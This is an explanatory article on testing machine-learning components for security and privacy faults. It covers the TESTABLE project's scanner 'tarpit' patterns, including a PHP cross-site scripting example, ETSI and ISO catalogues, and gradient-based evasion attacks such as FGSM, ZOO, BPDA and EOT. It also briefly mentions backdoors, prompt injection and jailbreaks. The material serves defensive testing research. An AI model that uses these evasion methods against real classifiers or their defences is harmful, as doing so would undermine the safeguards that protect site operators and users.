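# Security and privacy testability of machine-learning components

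## What testability means for software with a machine-learning component

Testability is how readily a given kind of test can reveal a fault in a piece of software. Engineers have studied it for decades, mostly in programs where programmers wrote every rule. A machine-learning component differs because it combines a trained model with the code that prepares the model's input and acts on its output. It usually sits inside a larger program, for example as a spam filter in a mail server or a language model in a customer-service site. The component can pass every test in a test suite and still have a security fault, which lets an outsider change what the program does, or a privacy fault, which lets an outsider learn things that the program's owner meant to keep private.

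Definitions of testability vary. Garousi, Felderer and Kılıçaslan (2018), in *A survey on software testability*, mapped 208 papers and defined it as the degree to which a system "supports its own testing". The most common factors in those papers are observability and controllability. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 25010, testability depends on the test criteria as well as the artifact under test. *A Testability Analysis Framework for Non-Functional Properties* (2018) adopts this qualification. So it makes little sense to call a program testable without naming the fault, because the same image model can be easy to test for crashes and very hard to test for hidden behaviour.

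### Control, observation and the test oracle

A tester needs to control the component's input and internal state. *How Testable is Business Software?* (Schrammel, 2020) gives the example of a product record that expires after 30 days. A test that waits a month is impractical, so the tester can check the expired case only if the programmer has provided a way to substitute a fake clock. Network connections, random-number generators and parallel threads reduce the tester's control in the same way.

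A test must also be able to observe what the code does. In another of Schrammel's examples, a method sends a message, catches any error and writes it to a log, so the caller gets nothing back that a test could check. Schrammel analysed 40 open-source Java repositories, about 8 million lines, and found that on average 21% of the lines were hard to unit test (test as small pieces in isolation) for reasons like this, which don't depend on a learned model. The analysis errs towards calling code testable, so the true share is probably higher.

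The tester also needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine whether an observed output is correct. The oracle is trivial for a routine that sorts a list, but the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that many programs have none. People often write a program to compute a quantity because they do not already know the answer. Weyuker called a program "non-testable" when no oracle exists or when working out the correct answer is too hard in practice.

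"Non-testable" is slightly too strong, since partial remedies exist. Weyuker discussed the pseudo-oracle, a program written separately to meet the same specification. Any disagreement between the two programs indicates an error. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, extend the argument to machine-learning software and note a weakness of this remedy: separate implementations can share the same mistake. They also describe metamorphic testing, in which the tester does not know the right output but does know how it should behave when the input changes. For example, a mirrored photo of a dog should still be classified as a dog.

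### A photo classifier behind an upload form

For example, a marketplace website might ask sellers to upload a photo of each item. A model sorts the photo into one of a few hundred categories, and the site publishes the listing automatically unless the category is "weapon".

Conventional tests cover much of this. They can check that the form rejects an oversized file and a program renamed to look like a picture, that only logged-in sellers can upload, and that the resizing step produces an array of the right shape. The tester can also replace the model with a stand-in that always returns "weapon" and confirm that the listing stays offline. For each of these tests, the tester knows the correct result in advance, and repeating the test gives the same result.

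A photo of a kitchen knife has a test oracle if somebody has labelled it "kitchenware", but the next million uploads have no labels. Developers therefore rely on a score, such as 96% correct on 10,000 labelled photos that they kept out of training. This score indicates how well the model classifies similar photos. It does not show whether a seller could alter the pixels in a picture of a pistol, too slightly for a buyer to notice, so that the model classifies it as a toy. If a seller could, a test suite that runs every line of the upload code would still pass, because none of those lines is wrong.

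### Four properties that get in the way

Machine-learning components are opaque because their behaviour is learned. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers mainly from the aircraft, rail and car industries, explain that data essentially determine how such a component behaves, whereas instructions determine how a classical algorithm behaves. An engineer at the marketplace can print out all the model's parameters, but will find no line about pistols and learn almost nothing about how the model handles them. Researchers have tried to adapt code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test suite runs, by measuring the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates. Marijan and Gotlieb report that test sets with full neuron coverage are easy to find, but that the network can remain vulnerable to trivial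 adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong output.

Nondeterminism means that the same input can produce different outputs. An image classifier with fixed parameters gives nearly the same scores for the same photo every time, but those scores can change when developers retrain it. A language model usually draws each word from a probability distribution, so its output can vary at every call. Marijan and Gotlieb treat nondeterminism as intrinsic to machine learning and do not separate these two cases. Developers respond to nondeterminism by loosening their tests. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) describes oracle approximation, in which a test passes if the output falls within a set distance of the expected value, and cites earlier work that found it in up to 25% of the assertions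 in deep-learning libraries. A tolerance wide enough to allow for random noise can also hide a small real fault.

Weak specification is a property of the requirement. The IEEE's glossary of software engineering, quoted in *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013), defines testability partly as the degree to which a requirement's wording permits test criteria. "Give every photo its correct category" does badly by that standard. In practice, the requirement is a set of examples that people have labelled, which may not settle whether a replica pistol is a toy or a weapon. Delseny and colleagues list specifiability among their seven main challenges for certifying learned systems. The problem is worse for security, because an attacker can choose inputs that nobody thought to label.

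The input space is also very large. A colour photo 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible photos has more than 362,000 digits. Inputs that fool the model can be extremely rare among these and still differ only slightly from a photo the attacker already has. One adversarial example proves that a fault exists, but, as Marijan and Gotlieb stress, a search that finds none does not prove that there are none. Formal verification could in principle provide that proof, but the methods in their 2022 survey either handled only small networks or restricted how many input values could change. The underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows.

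### Security tests, privacy tests and the main attacks

Security testers look for ways to make the component misbehave, while privacy testers look for ways to extract information about the training data or the model. The two need different oracles because a person can see that a pistol labelled as a toy is an error, but a privacy fault can exist even when every output is correct. For example, a classifier might label every photo correctly but be 99.9% confident on photos from its training set and 90% confident on new ones. Someone could then use the confidence figures to tell whose photos the developers used.

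Testing libraries largely treat security and privacy separately. *Amulet* (2025), a library for studying how a defence against one risk affects the others, lists some tools that specialise in privacy attacks and others that test a model's security. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the most comprehensive of the security libraries, also covers some privacy risks.

Several kinds of attack recur. In evasion, the attacker alters an input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong output, as in the pistol example. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data. This can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small yellow sticker in the corner of a photo. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, to change what the model does. In membership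 inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the model's training data.

Each attack also assumes some level of access to the model. White-box access means having the model's code and parameters, while black-box access means only being able to send inputs and read outputs. The marketplace's engineers have white-box access and a seller has black-box access. Because the engineers can observe more, they may easily find a fault that a seller would struggle to find, so they would be unwise to test with only black-box access.

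### Why attack tools follow the gradient

An attack tool is software that searches for inputs that break a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the correct label. An evasion attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to increase the loss, usually using the gradient of the loss to choose the changes.

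The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one for each number in the photo. Slope *gᵢ* is the rate at which the loss rises as the *i*-th number rises. For a small change *δ*, the new loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

If the attacker may shift each number by at most *ε*, the sum is largest when every shift has size *ε* and the same sign as its slope: δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). The loss then rises by about ε · Σ|gᵢ|. Choosing the shifts this way is called the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2015.

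A made-up example shows how much the direction of the shifts matters. Suppose every slope has size 0.00001 and the attacker shifts each of the photo's 150,528 numbers by 2 brightness levels out of 256. If every shift is in the direction that raises the loss, the loss rises by 2 × 150,528 × 0.00001, or about 3. Under the usual logarithmic loss, that divides the model's probability for the correct label by about 20. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the loss by about 0.008. The two altered photos would look much the same to a buyer. A tester who only adds random noise could test for a very long time and wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

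With white-box access, a tester can compute all 150,528 slopes in one backward pass through the network. A black-box tester who nudged one number at a time would need about that many extra queries for a single photo, although there are approximations that need fewer. More elaborate tools repeat the step, recomputing the slopes each time. DeepFool, for example, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, but its search is greedy and is not guaranteed to find it. All of these methods need informative slopes. If a rounding step or a defence removes them, the attack can fail even though the model is still easy to fool.

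### Attack tools and attack detectors

"Tools to detect adversarial attacks" can mean attack tools, which testers run against a model to find its weaknesses, usually before release. It can also mean attack detectors, which flag hostile inputs or tampered models, often while the system is in use. Their errors have different consequences. An attack tool that misses a weakness can make a vulnerable model appear safe. A detector can let hostile inputs or tampered models through, or raise false alarms that block legitimate ones.

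Evaluating attack tools and evaluating detectors also require different test material. An attack tool needs targets whose weakness the experimenter already knows. Providing such targets is one use of testability patterns, which are catalogued constructs that each hinder a class of testing tools and come with small examples. A detector needs a mix of hostile and harmless inputs.

The confusion is understandable because some libraries contain both. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, describe one Python library that combines attacks, defences, detection techniques and robustness metrics. They found 28 open-source robustness tools, most of them for deep learning and evasion, with much less support for language models. Only five had received a code change in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. CleverHans, a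 well-known attack library with over 6,400 stars on GitHub, was among the inactive tools. An inactive tool may still run well, but it lacks attacks developed since its last update, so a model that withstands its attacks may be vulnerable to newer ones.

### How often developers run such tests

In an early study of testing in practice, Openja and colleagues (2023) narrowed 29,972 GitHub repositories to 11 projects that contained a model and a usable set of tests, then classified samples of those tests by hand. They found tests of "security and privacy" in five projects. These tests made up 6.5% of the tests in paperless-ng, which files scanned documents, 1.6% in the self-driving platform Apollo, and between 0.3% and 1.4% in the other three.

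Paperless-ng resembles the photo site in that users feed it documents and a model tags them. Its security tests covered encryption, user sessions, access control and malformed data, but not whether the model's tags were right. The study counted "data poisoning" as a separate property and found tests for it in at least 90% of the projects. However, that category includes robustness to errors in the training data, so it is weak evidence that the tests were written with an attacker in mind. The sample is also small, at eleven projects.

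Newer counts cover agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as running commands or browsing. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects. Of these, 95 (60.5%) had security or safety tests, for example tests that a browsing agent cannot open forbidden domains. Only 8 (5.1%) had tests with prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) or other simulated attacks. The figures cover only whether tests exist, not whether they work. They cannot be combined with the 2023 figures to show a trend, because the 2023 figures give the share of tests within each project and cover a different kind of software.

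*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance in general testing. Across 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications, more than 70% of the testing effort went to deterministic parts such as tools and workflows. Less than 5% went to the part where the model plans, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests.

Developers also neglect tests that they could write, so not all of this is a measure of testability. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the code that handles model output in ten large agent systems. Existing tests ran 44% of its lines on average, ranging from 5% in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code, which suggests that habit and effort matter a lot. The paper's test generator found 122 bugs in such code, 88 of them previously unknown. Those were reliability bugs in the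 software around the model, where a developer can usually say what the right behaviour is. More tests of that kind would make the marketplace's upload page more reliable but would not help answer the question of the doctored pistol.

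## A catalogue of code that blinds security scanners, and its extension to machine learning

When a security scanner reports no faults, the developer usually cannot tell whether it checked the whole program or failed to follow large parts of it. TESTABLE, a European Union research project with nine partners that ran from 2021 to 2024, tried to measure how much of a program scanners can follow. Its researchers began with ordinary web applications, where a fault can be traced to specific lines of code, and planned to extend the method to machine-learning components.

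### Testability as a second axis of risk

Risk scores for software usually use indicators such as code size, complexity, number of changes and number of developers to estimate how likely an application is to contain a vulnerability. Compagna, Pellegrino and colleagues object in their 2022 poster, *Testability-driven security and privacy testing for Web Applications*, that a team can do little about these indicators once a project is running, so a warning based on them gives the team nothing to fix.

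They therefore add testability as a second measure. *More secure web applications with privacy incorporated*, the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, describes the aim as combining the two measures to quantify a program's security and privacy risks. An application is most worrying when it is both likely to contain a vulnerability and hard to test.

The poster's example has two applications, one with a 40% chance of containing a vulnerability and the other with a 63% chance. If the 63% application avoids constructs that testing tools handle poorly, its developers can expect to find most of its faults before release, so it may end up more secure than the 40% application. The poster first labels the 40% application A1 and the 63% application A2, then reverses the labels in its explanation, but the argument still works if the reader follows the percentages.

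The poster has no formula for this, but a made-up calculation shows how the order can reverse. Let *V* be the chance that an application contains a vulnerability, and *d* the chance that testing reveals it if it is there. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the application is vulnerable anyway is

V(1 − d) / (1 − Vd).

Suppose testing reveals 90% of such faults in the 63% application and 30% in the 40% application. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden vulnerability is about 15% in the first case and 32% in the second. Finding *d* is difficult. The number of confusing constructs in the code is a clue, but nobody can convert that number directly into a probability. In 2022 the project had not yet combined the two axes into a single score, which the poster lists as future work.

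### How a function called by name hides a fault

The project first studied static scanners, which read a program's source code without running it. To find injection faults, in which an attacker's text ends up inside a command or a web page, a static scanner looks for a path from a source, where outside data enters the program, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input. The scanner marks data from the source as tainted and follows it through assignments and function calls. If tainted data reaches a sink without passing through code that cleans it, the scanner reports a vulnerability.

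Compagna and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong with six lines of PHP, a common language for websites. With the names changed for readability, they are:

```php
1  function same($text) {
2      return $text;
3  }
4  $input = $_GET["name"];
5  $output = call_user_func("same", $input);
6  echo $output;
```

Line 4 is the source because it reads a value from the web address, which anyone can write. Line 6 is the sink because it prints that value into the page. An attacker can put a script into the address and send the link to a victim, whose browser then runs the script as though it came from the site. The researchers added this fault, called cross-site scripting, so that they would know before running a scanner that it should report one.

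Line 5 is the tarpit, the part of the pattern that stops the scanner. It uses `call_user_func` to call the function `same` by a name stored as text, which PHP looks up when the program runs. If the line were `$output = same($input);`, the scanner could match the call to lines 1 to 3, see that the function returns its input, and carry the taint from `$input` to `$output`. With `call_user_func`, it can do this only if it has a rule for treating the text "same" as a function's name. Otherwise, it finds no connection between the two variables, treats `$output` as harmless and reports nothing. Only two of the six PHP scanners in the project's tests found the fault.

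*Testability Tarpits*, the 2022 study by Al Kassar, Clerici and colleagues that the poster summarises, also tested harder versions. When the program first stored the function's name in a variable, only one scanner still found the fault. When the program built the name from a fixed beginning and a variable ending, or when the name could not be worked out from the code at all, none did. The last case is a general limit of static analysis, because the necessary information does not exist until the program runs, whereas the original six lines contain everything the scanner needs.

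The same construct hid a real vulnerability in Mantis Bug Tracker, a popular program for recording software faults. The program took the name of an action from a web request, built a file name from it and ran that file, so an attacker could influence which code the server ran. In the process, one function called another by name, although the name never changed. Most of the scanners missed the vulnerability. When the researchers replaced that one line with an ordinary call, the scanners could report it.

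### Building the patterns and measuring the scanners

Al Kassar and colleagues collected patterns by working through every chapter of the PHP and JavaScript manuals, along with users' comments about corner cases and the languages' built-in functions. For PHP, they also made sure their examples covered every instruction in the intermediate code that PHP translates a program into before running it.

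The researchers started with a tiny program containing a cross-site scripting fault that every scanner could find. They then inserted one language construct between the source and the sink and ran the scanners again. If at least one scanner missed the fault, they kept the construct as a tarpit. This produced 122 tarpits for PHP and 153 for JavaScript.

A scanner can also pass such a test without tracking the data accurately. In one JavaScript example, a list holds three harmless letters and one value from the attacker, and the program calculates which item to print. One commercial scanner correctly reported a fault when the program printed the attacker's value. It reported the same fault when the researchers changed the program to print a harmless letter, so it was treating the whole list as tainted. The researchers kept 27 such negative tests, 7 for PHP and 20 for JavaScript, to distinguish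 scanners that track the attacker's data from those that also flag harmless data near it.

The study covers nine products but counts 11 scanners, six for PHP and five for JavaScript, because two commercial products appear in both groups. The best scanners handled about 50% of the PHP tarpits and 60% of the JavaScript ones. Together, the PHP scanners handled about 66% and the JavaScript scanners about 85%. Adding a second scanner always covered some constructs that the first missed.

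These percentages depend on which scanners took part, because a pattern entered the catalogue only if at least one of them failed on it. For 24 of the patterns, the only scanner that failed was NodeJsScan, an open-source JavaScript scanner. Without those 24, a score of 60% would drop to about 53%. The scores are useful for comparing scanners and for showing developers what to fix, but they do not mean that the best PHP scanner can analyze half of all PHP code.

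### How often real programs contain tarpits

The more often programmers use constructs that defeat a scanner, the less code it can read. The researchers wrote search rules for the PHP patterns and ran them on 3,341 open-source applications: 3,000 from GitHub, split evenly among low, medium and high popularity, and the rest from a site that offers example projects for developers to copy. The average application contained 21 different tarpits. The simplest form of calling a function by name appeared in more than 500 applications.

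Many of the obstacles are ordinary programming features. Among the popular projects, 81% raise exceptions, the standard way to signal an error, but none of the six scanners handled the test for exceptions. About 97% use objects, which only one of the four open-source scanners supported. A developer who follows good practice will therefore write a lot of code that at least one scanner cannot analyze.

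The study's abstract overstates how quickly the best scanner gets stuck. It says even the best tools meet a tarpit within 20 consecutive instructions, but that figure combines the tarpits of all the scanners. Counting only the constructs that defeat a particular scanner, the researchers found one tarpit per 47 instructions for one commercial product and one per 203 for the other. Even at the lower rate, a popular project of average size in the sample, about 62,000 instructions, would contain roughly 300 tarpits.

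A tarpit matters for security only if an attacker's data can pass through it to reach a dangerous operation, so most of those 300 places may be harmless. To find out how many vulnerabilities were hidden, the researchers had to remove some of the tarpits.

### What appeared after the researchers rewrote the code

They ran two experiments. In the first, they chose ten projects, each with a publicly known vulnerability that a commercial scanner missed and at least one tarpit on the path from source to sink. They rewrote the tarpits by hand until the scanner found the vulnerability. In the second, they wrote a program that replaced five simple PHP tarpits wherever they occurred in the 3,341 applications, and ran one commercial scanner before and after the replacements.

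| | Rewritten by hand | Rewritten automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Applications changed | 10 | 1,170 |
| New alerts | 503 | 9,420 |
| New alerts inspected | 503 | about 2,700 |
| Real vulnerabilities among them | 224 | 370 |
| Confirmed by developers | 71 | 111 |

The scanners found all ten known vulnerabilities after the manual rewriting. That success rate is weak evidence of how well rewriting would work on other programs, because the researchers chose projects in which a tarpit was already blocking detection. Many of the 224 vulnerabilities were in old versions of the software, which partly explains why developers confirmed so few of them.

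The automatic experiment is better evidence. The scanner stayed the same and the five replacements preserved the programs' behaviour, so the new alerts appeared because the scanner could follow more of the code. But they appeared in only 72 of the 1,170 altered applications, and the researchers found real vulnerabilities in 43. Removing five kinds of tarpit therefore made a large difference in a few programs but no visible difference in most.

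About six in seven of the inspected alerts were false. Al Kassar and colleagues argue that their rewriting did not cause these errors, since a scanner that can follow more code will also make more of its usual mistakes. Developers still have to check the false alarms, and the burden varies a lot between projects. In Mantis Bug Tracker, 73 replacements led to one real vulnerability and 207 false alarms. In another popular project, 16 replacements led to ten real vulnerabilities and ten false alarms. When an application produced 50 or more new alerts of one type, the researchers inspected a 20% sample and checked the rest only if the sample contained a real vulnerability. The count of 370 real vulnerabilities may therefore be too low.

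Some tarpits were harder to remove without changing the program. A bakery's ordering site used a line of JavaScript to send visitors to another page, and none of the PHP scanners could follow the redirect. The researchers replaced the JavaScript with a PHP command that loads the second page directly. This let the scanner follow the data, but it also gave the second page access to variables it could not reach before, so the altered program might contain faults that the original lacks. In other cases a developer had to add a note explaining where the data went.

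### How many vulnerabilities did developers confirm?

The project's publications disagree on this. The 2022 study's headline result is 440 potential vulnerabilities in 48 projects, of which the developers of 31 projects confirmed 182. The 182 equals the sum of the 71 confirmed in the manual experiment and the 111 confirmed in the automatic one. The 440 is one less than the sum of the 370 vulnerabilities from the automatic experiment and the 71 confirmed ones from the manual experiment.

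The poster reports 188 confirmed vulnerabilities, 55 of them in projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars. A few late replies from developers could explain the 188. The 55 looks like a mistake, because it is the number of vulnerabilities the researchers found in popular projects during the automatic experiment, and developers had confirmed only 36 of those. The study's abstract gives 38 confirmed vulnerabilities in popular projects across both experiments. *Testability Tarpits* (Compagna, 2023), a later talk on the study with a nearly identical title, went back to 182 confirmed vulnerabilities, 38 of them in popular projects. These figures are preferable to the poster's.

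### The OWASP catalogue

The project passed its patterns to OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guides and tools for web security. The OWASP catalogue adds Java to the original two languages and now has 332 patterns (105 for JavaScript, 84 for PHP and 143 for Java), with 520 small test programs. A companion program can evaluate a scanner by running it on the test programs, or search an application for the patterns.

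Only 75 of the 332 patterns have reached version 1.0. The rest, including the PHP pattern for functions called by name, are drafts. Work on the catalogue seems to have slowed as the project's funding ended. In January 2025, an activity page from OWASP (2024) showed the last change to the catalogue in March 2024 and to the companion program in May 2024. Existing patterns still work without edits, but languages gain new features and scanners improve, so an old measurement gradually becomes a poor guide to current scanners.

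Publishing the test programs could also let a scanner's developers score well by adding a special rule for each one, without making the scanner much better at analysing real code. Testing with private variants of the same patterns would help catch this. The catalogue covers only program code, not machine-learning components.

### The plan for machine learning

According to the poster, the project will create patterns that hinder security and privacy testing of machine-learning components, then measure them against tools "to detect adversarial machine learning attacks". This phrase could mean attack tools, attack detectors or both, and each kind needs different patterns. A pattern for attack tools would make an existing weakness hard to find, while one for detectors would make a hostile input hard to distinguish from a harmless one.

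The recipe for code might transfer to the marketplace's photo classifier as follows. Suppose an attack tool easily finds a doctored photo of a pistol that the classifier labels as a toy. The experimenter adds a step that rounds the brightness of every pixel before the photo reaches the model. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so a tool that follows the gradient has no direction to search in and may report that it found nothing. If another search method still finds such a photo, the rounding step is a tarpit, because it hid the weakness without removing it.

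CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* covers September 2022 to August 2024 but mostly describes the first year's work. It reports that, as part of this plan, the project had reviewed machine-learning vulnerabilities, evaluated tools and identified a set of patterns, but it does not name the patterns or give their number. It also reports more than 150 patterns delivered in the first year, without separating machine learning from ordinary code.

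CORDIS's *TEStabiliTy pAttern-driven weB appLication sEcurity and privacy testing* lists three reports on the subject among the project's public deliverables. One defines the scope of AI and machine-learning testing and, according to its one-sentence description, covers the patterns such testing needs to consider. The other two, an intermediate and a final report, evaluate how well the project's testing techniques perform. Neither these descriptions nor the OWASP catalogue includes the patterns, so a developer cannot download them and run a tool on them as they can with the PHP examples.

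The project's published papers, which are easier to find, include *Indicators of Attack Failure*, on attacks that fail for the wrong reason; *AttackBench*, which compares attack tools; and several studies of machine-learning filters for websites. They study obstacles to testing and the quality of the tools through experiments rather than catalogue entries. One of the closing questions in Compagna's 2023 talk, two years into the project, was still whether the approach would work for machine learning.

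### Two catalogues from standards bodies

Standards bodies have also tried to list what makes AI hard to test and what testers can do about it. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, lists the relevant system characteristics as flexibility and adaptability, autonomy, evolution, bias, complexity, non-determinism, and a group made up of transparency, interpretability and explainability. It then sets out challenges for testers, including test data, poor specifications and systems that keep learning after release, and treats the lack of a test oracle as the main challenge.

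These characteristics are much broader than TESTABLE's patterns. A PHP pattern identifies which tools will fail and which step causes the failure. "Non-determinism", for example, could mean random word choice or changes after retraining, so a tester who reads that label can expect trouble but cannot tell which tools will fail or why.

ISO and IEC began a periodic review of the 2020 report in October 2025. The following month they published *Overview of testing AI systems* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025). They link the two documents but do not state in the newer one's foreword that it replaces the older one. The newer document moves the characteristics of AI systems to an annex and organises testing around risks. It also adds two stages, one for data quality and one for the model, between testing the smallest units of code and testing the assembled system. At the marketplace, someone would then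 be responsible for checking the labels on the training photos and attacking the classifier directly before anyone tests the upload page as a whole.

The 2025 document defines risk as the probability of a negative event combined with its severity. Neither axis measures testability. A team using this definition would rank the risk of a pistol being misclassified as a toy by how likely and how harmful the error is. The ranking would not change if the team learned that its attack tool could not follow the classifier's gradient. TESTABLE's second axis would add this information. The poster leaves out severity, though, and a complete score would presumably need probability, severity and testability.

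*Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, catalogues attacks that testers can use. It sorts 20 techniques by the access they need. Twelve need full knowledge of the model (white-box access), and nine of those use its gradient. The other eight need no knowledge of the model (black-box access). ETSI rates each technique on how much computation it needs, how many queries it makes and the quality of its results, which mainly means how small a change it needs to fool the model. For example, the Fast Gradient Sign Method is fast but produces low-quality results, while the slower Carlini/Wagner attack produces very good ones.

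Some black-box techniques reconstruct the missing gradient. The ZOO attack raises one input number *xᵢ* by a tiny amount *h*, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the model's outputs:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h.

Here *f* is the function whose slope the tester wants, and *eᵢ* means that only the *i*-th number changes. Because each slope takes two queries, ZOO works on randomly chosen numbers and shrinks the search space. The tester can also train a surrogate, a separate model that performs the same task, and attack that instead. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. According to ETSI, transfer also justifies building a database of such examples to reuse in testing.

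The ratings are a rough guide at best. ETSI rates the query efficiency of Square Attack, a random-search technique, as low in its summary table and high in the accompanying text. The catalogue also does not show which obstacles defeat which techniques. A tester with full access to the marketplace's classifier might pick a gradient-based attack without learning from the ratings that a rounding step could stop it. A table combining the ETSI list with a set of machine-learning patterns would fill that gap. Each cell would record whether a given attack still finds a known weakness when a given obstacle is present.

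ETSI also leaves out integration testing, which examines how a component works with the rest of a system. This is a serious omission for web applications. The model and the upload form may each pass their own tests while the resizing code between them changes a photo enough to make an attack succeed or fail.

### What carries over from code to models

The best idea in the code catalogue is to plant a known fault, add one obstacle and see which tools still find the fault. This should work for evasion attacks, where the experimenter can keep one altered photo as proof that the fault exists. Privacy faults are harder to test this way because the evidence for them is usually a difference in averages over many records.

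Scoring is also more complicated. A static scanner with fixed settings either reports the fault in the six-line PHP program or does not, but an attack tool may succeed from one starting point and fail from another, or succeed only after more steps. ETSI notes that one common family of gradient attacks needs careful tuning to give its best results. A badly configured tool could therefore make a harmless step look like a tarpit. To prevent this, an entry in a machine-learning catalogue would have to specify the tool's settings, the allowed size of change and the number of attempts, and give a success rate instead of a yes or no.

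It is harder to know when a machine-learning catalogue is complete. Al Kassar and colleagues could go through PHP's manual and its finite set of instructions, though they still expected new language features to produce new patterns. No manual lists everything a trained model might do. The closest equivalent would be the list of operations in a machine-learning library, such as rounding, random cropping or picking the highest score. A catalogue built from that list could cover the code around the model quite well, but it would miss obstacles that arise from training.

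The researchers could find code tarpits automatically because recognising a construct is easier than working out what it does. A search rule can match every use of `call_user_func` without determining which function the program will call. The same approach could find a rounding step in the marketplace's image-processing code. The tester could then replace that step with a smooth approximation while searching for doctored photos, and run any that turn up through the original code to check that the attack works. The check matters because the approximation, like the altered redirect on the bakery's site, changes what the program does.

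A property of a trained model often has no specific location in the code, so a search rule cannot find it. Retraining produces a different model, perhaps with different weaknesses. Comparing results before and after retraining therefore does not isolate the obstacle, whereas the researchers could isolate it in PHP by changing only one line.

Some obstacles also serve a purpose, unlike the function call in Mantis Bug Tracker, which was removed without loss because the name never changed. The marketplace might hide its classifier's confidence figures to keep its training data private. Hiding them makes black-box testing harder for both attackers and honest testers. The engineers can keep the figures hidden on the public site and give their own testers a private copy of the classifier that shows them.

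*Testability Pattern-driven Web Application Security and Privacy Testing* (Khodayari and Seidel, 2022), a presentation on behalf of the project, suggests additional layers of defence for properties that nobody can remove or work around. At the marketplace, a person could review photos from new sellers before the listings go live. This would not make the classifier any easier to test, but the reviewer could still catch a doctored pistol that the classifier missed.

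## Image classifiers whose defences make attacks fail for the wrong reason

Developers can defend an image classifier against adversarial examples by training it differently or by adding steps around it, such as compressing every photo before classification. To test the defence, they run an attack tool on it and report the robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the tool has altered them by no more than a stated amount. A high robust accuracy may mean that few alterations within that limit cause errors. It may also mean that the defence disrupted the tool's search for such alterations, and that an attacker with a better tool could still find them.

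### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of these defences claimed robustness to white-box attacks without offering a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left an attack tool without a useful slope to follow. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the developers' own limits on image changes.

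A defence can make gradients useless in three ways. Gradients can be missing or wrong ("shattered") because a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, or because the arithmetic loses precision. They can be random because the defence alters each image differently every time, so the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. They can also shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control when the defence passes the image through a long loop of calculations, because the gradients of all the steps are multiplied together.

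Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The developers combined this with adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. They reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that result, then cut the accuracy to 30% with a better attack. Adversarial training alone kept it at about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier easier to fool, even though it had looked harder to fool in the original tests.

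### Recovering a usable slope

Suppose the marketplace's upload code rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16. Pixels at 150 and 151 both become 144, so the slope there is zero. But a pixel at 153 becomes 160, so the rounding amplifies an attacker's 3-level change, from 150 to 153, into a 16-level change in what the model receives.

Athalye and colleagues get around such steps with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The tester runs the photo through the real rounding step to get the model's output, but computes the slopes as if rounding returned the photo unchanged. If *g* is the rounding step, *f* the classifier and *x̂* the current photo, the approximation is

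∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂).

This works because a rounded photo is close to the original. If a step changes its input more drastically, the tester substitutes a smooth function that resembles the step, but only to compute the slopes. When Athalye and colleagues also used the smooth function to compute the output, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

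For random defences, the tester averages the slope over many random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))],

where *t* is a randomly chosen transformation. One of the 2018 defences randomly resized and padded each photo, and its developers had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack left the classifier 32.8% accurate. EOT reduced that to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

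Both techniques require knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attack is one that a tester designs after the defence is complete, using everything known about it. Athalye and colleagues think anyone who proposes a defence must attempt an adaptive attack on it.

They also list five results that suggest the attack's search is broken: a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack; a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack; random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed; allowing larger changes does not help the attack; and an attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some images. Each result involves a contradiction. For example, a white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can, so worse results with more information point to a fault in the test.

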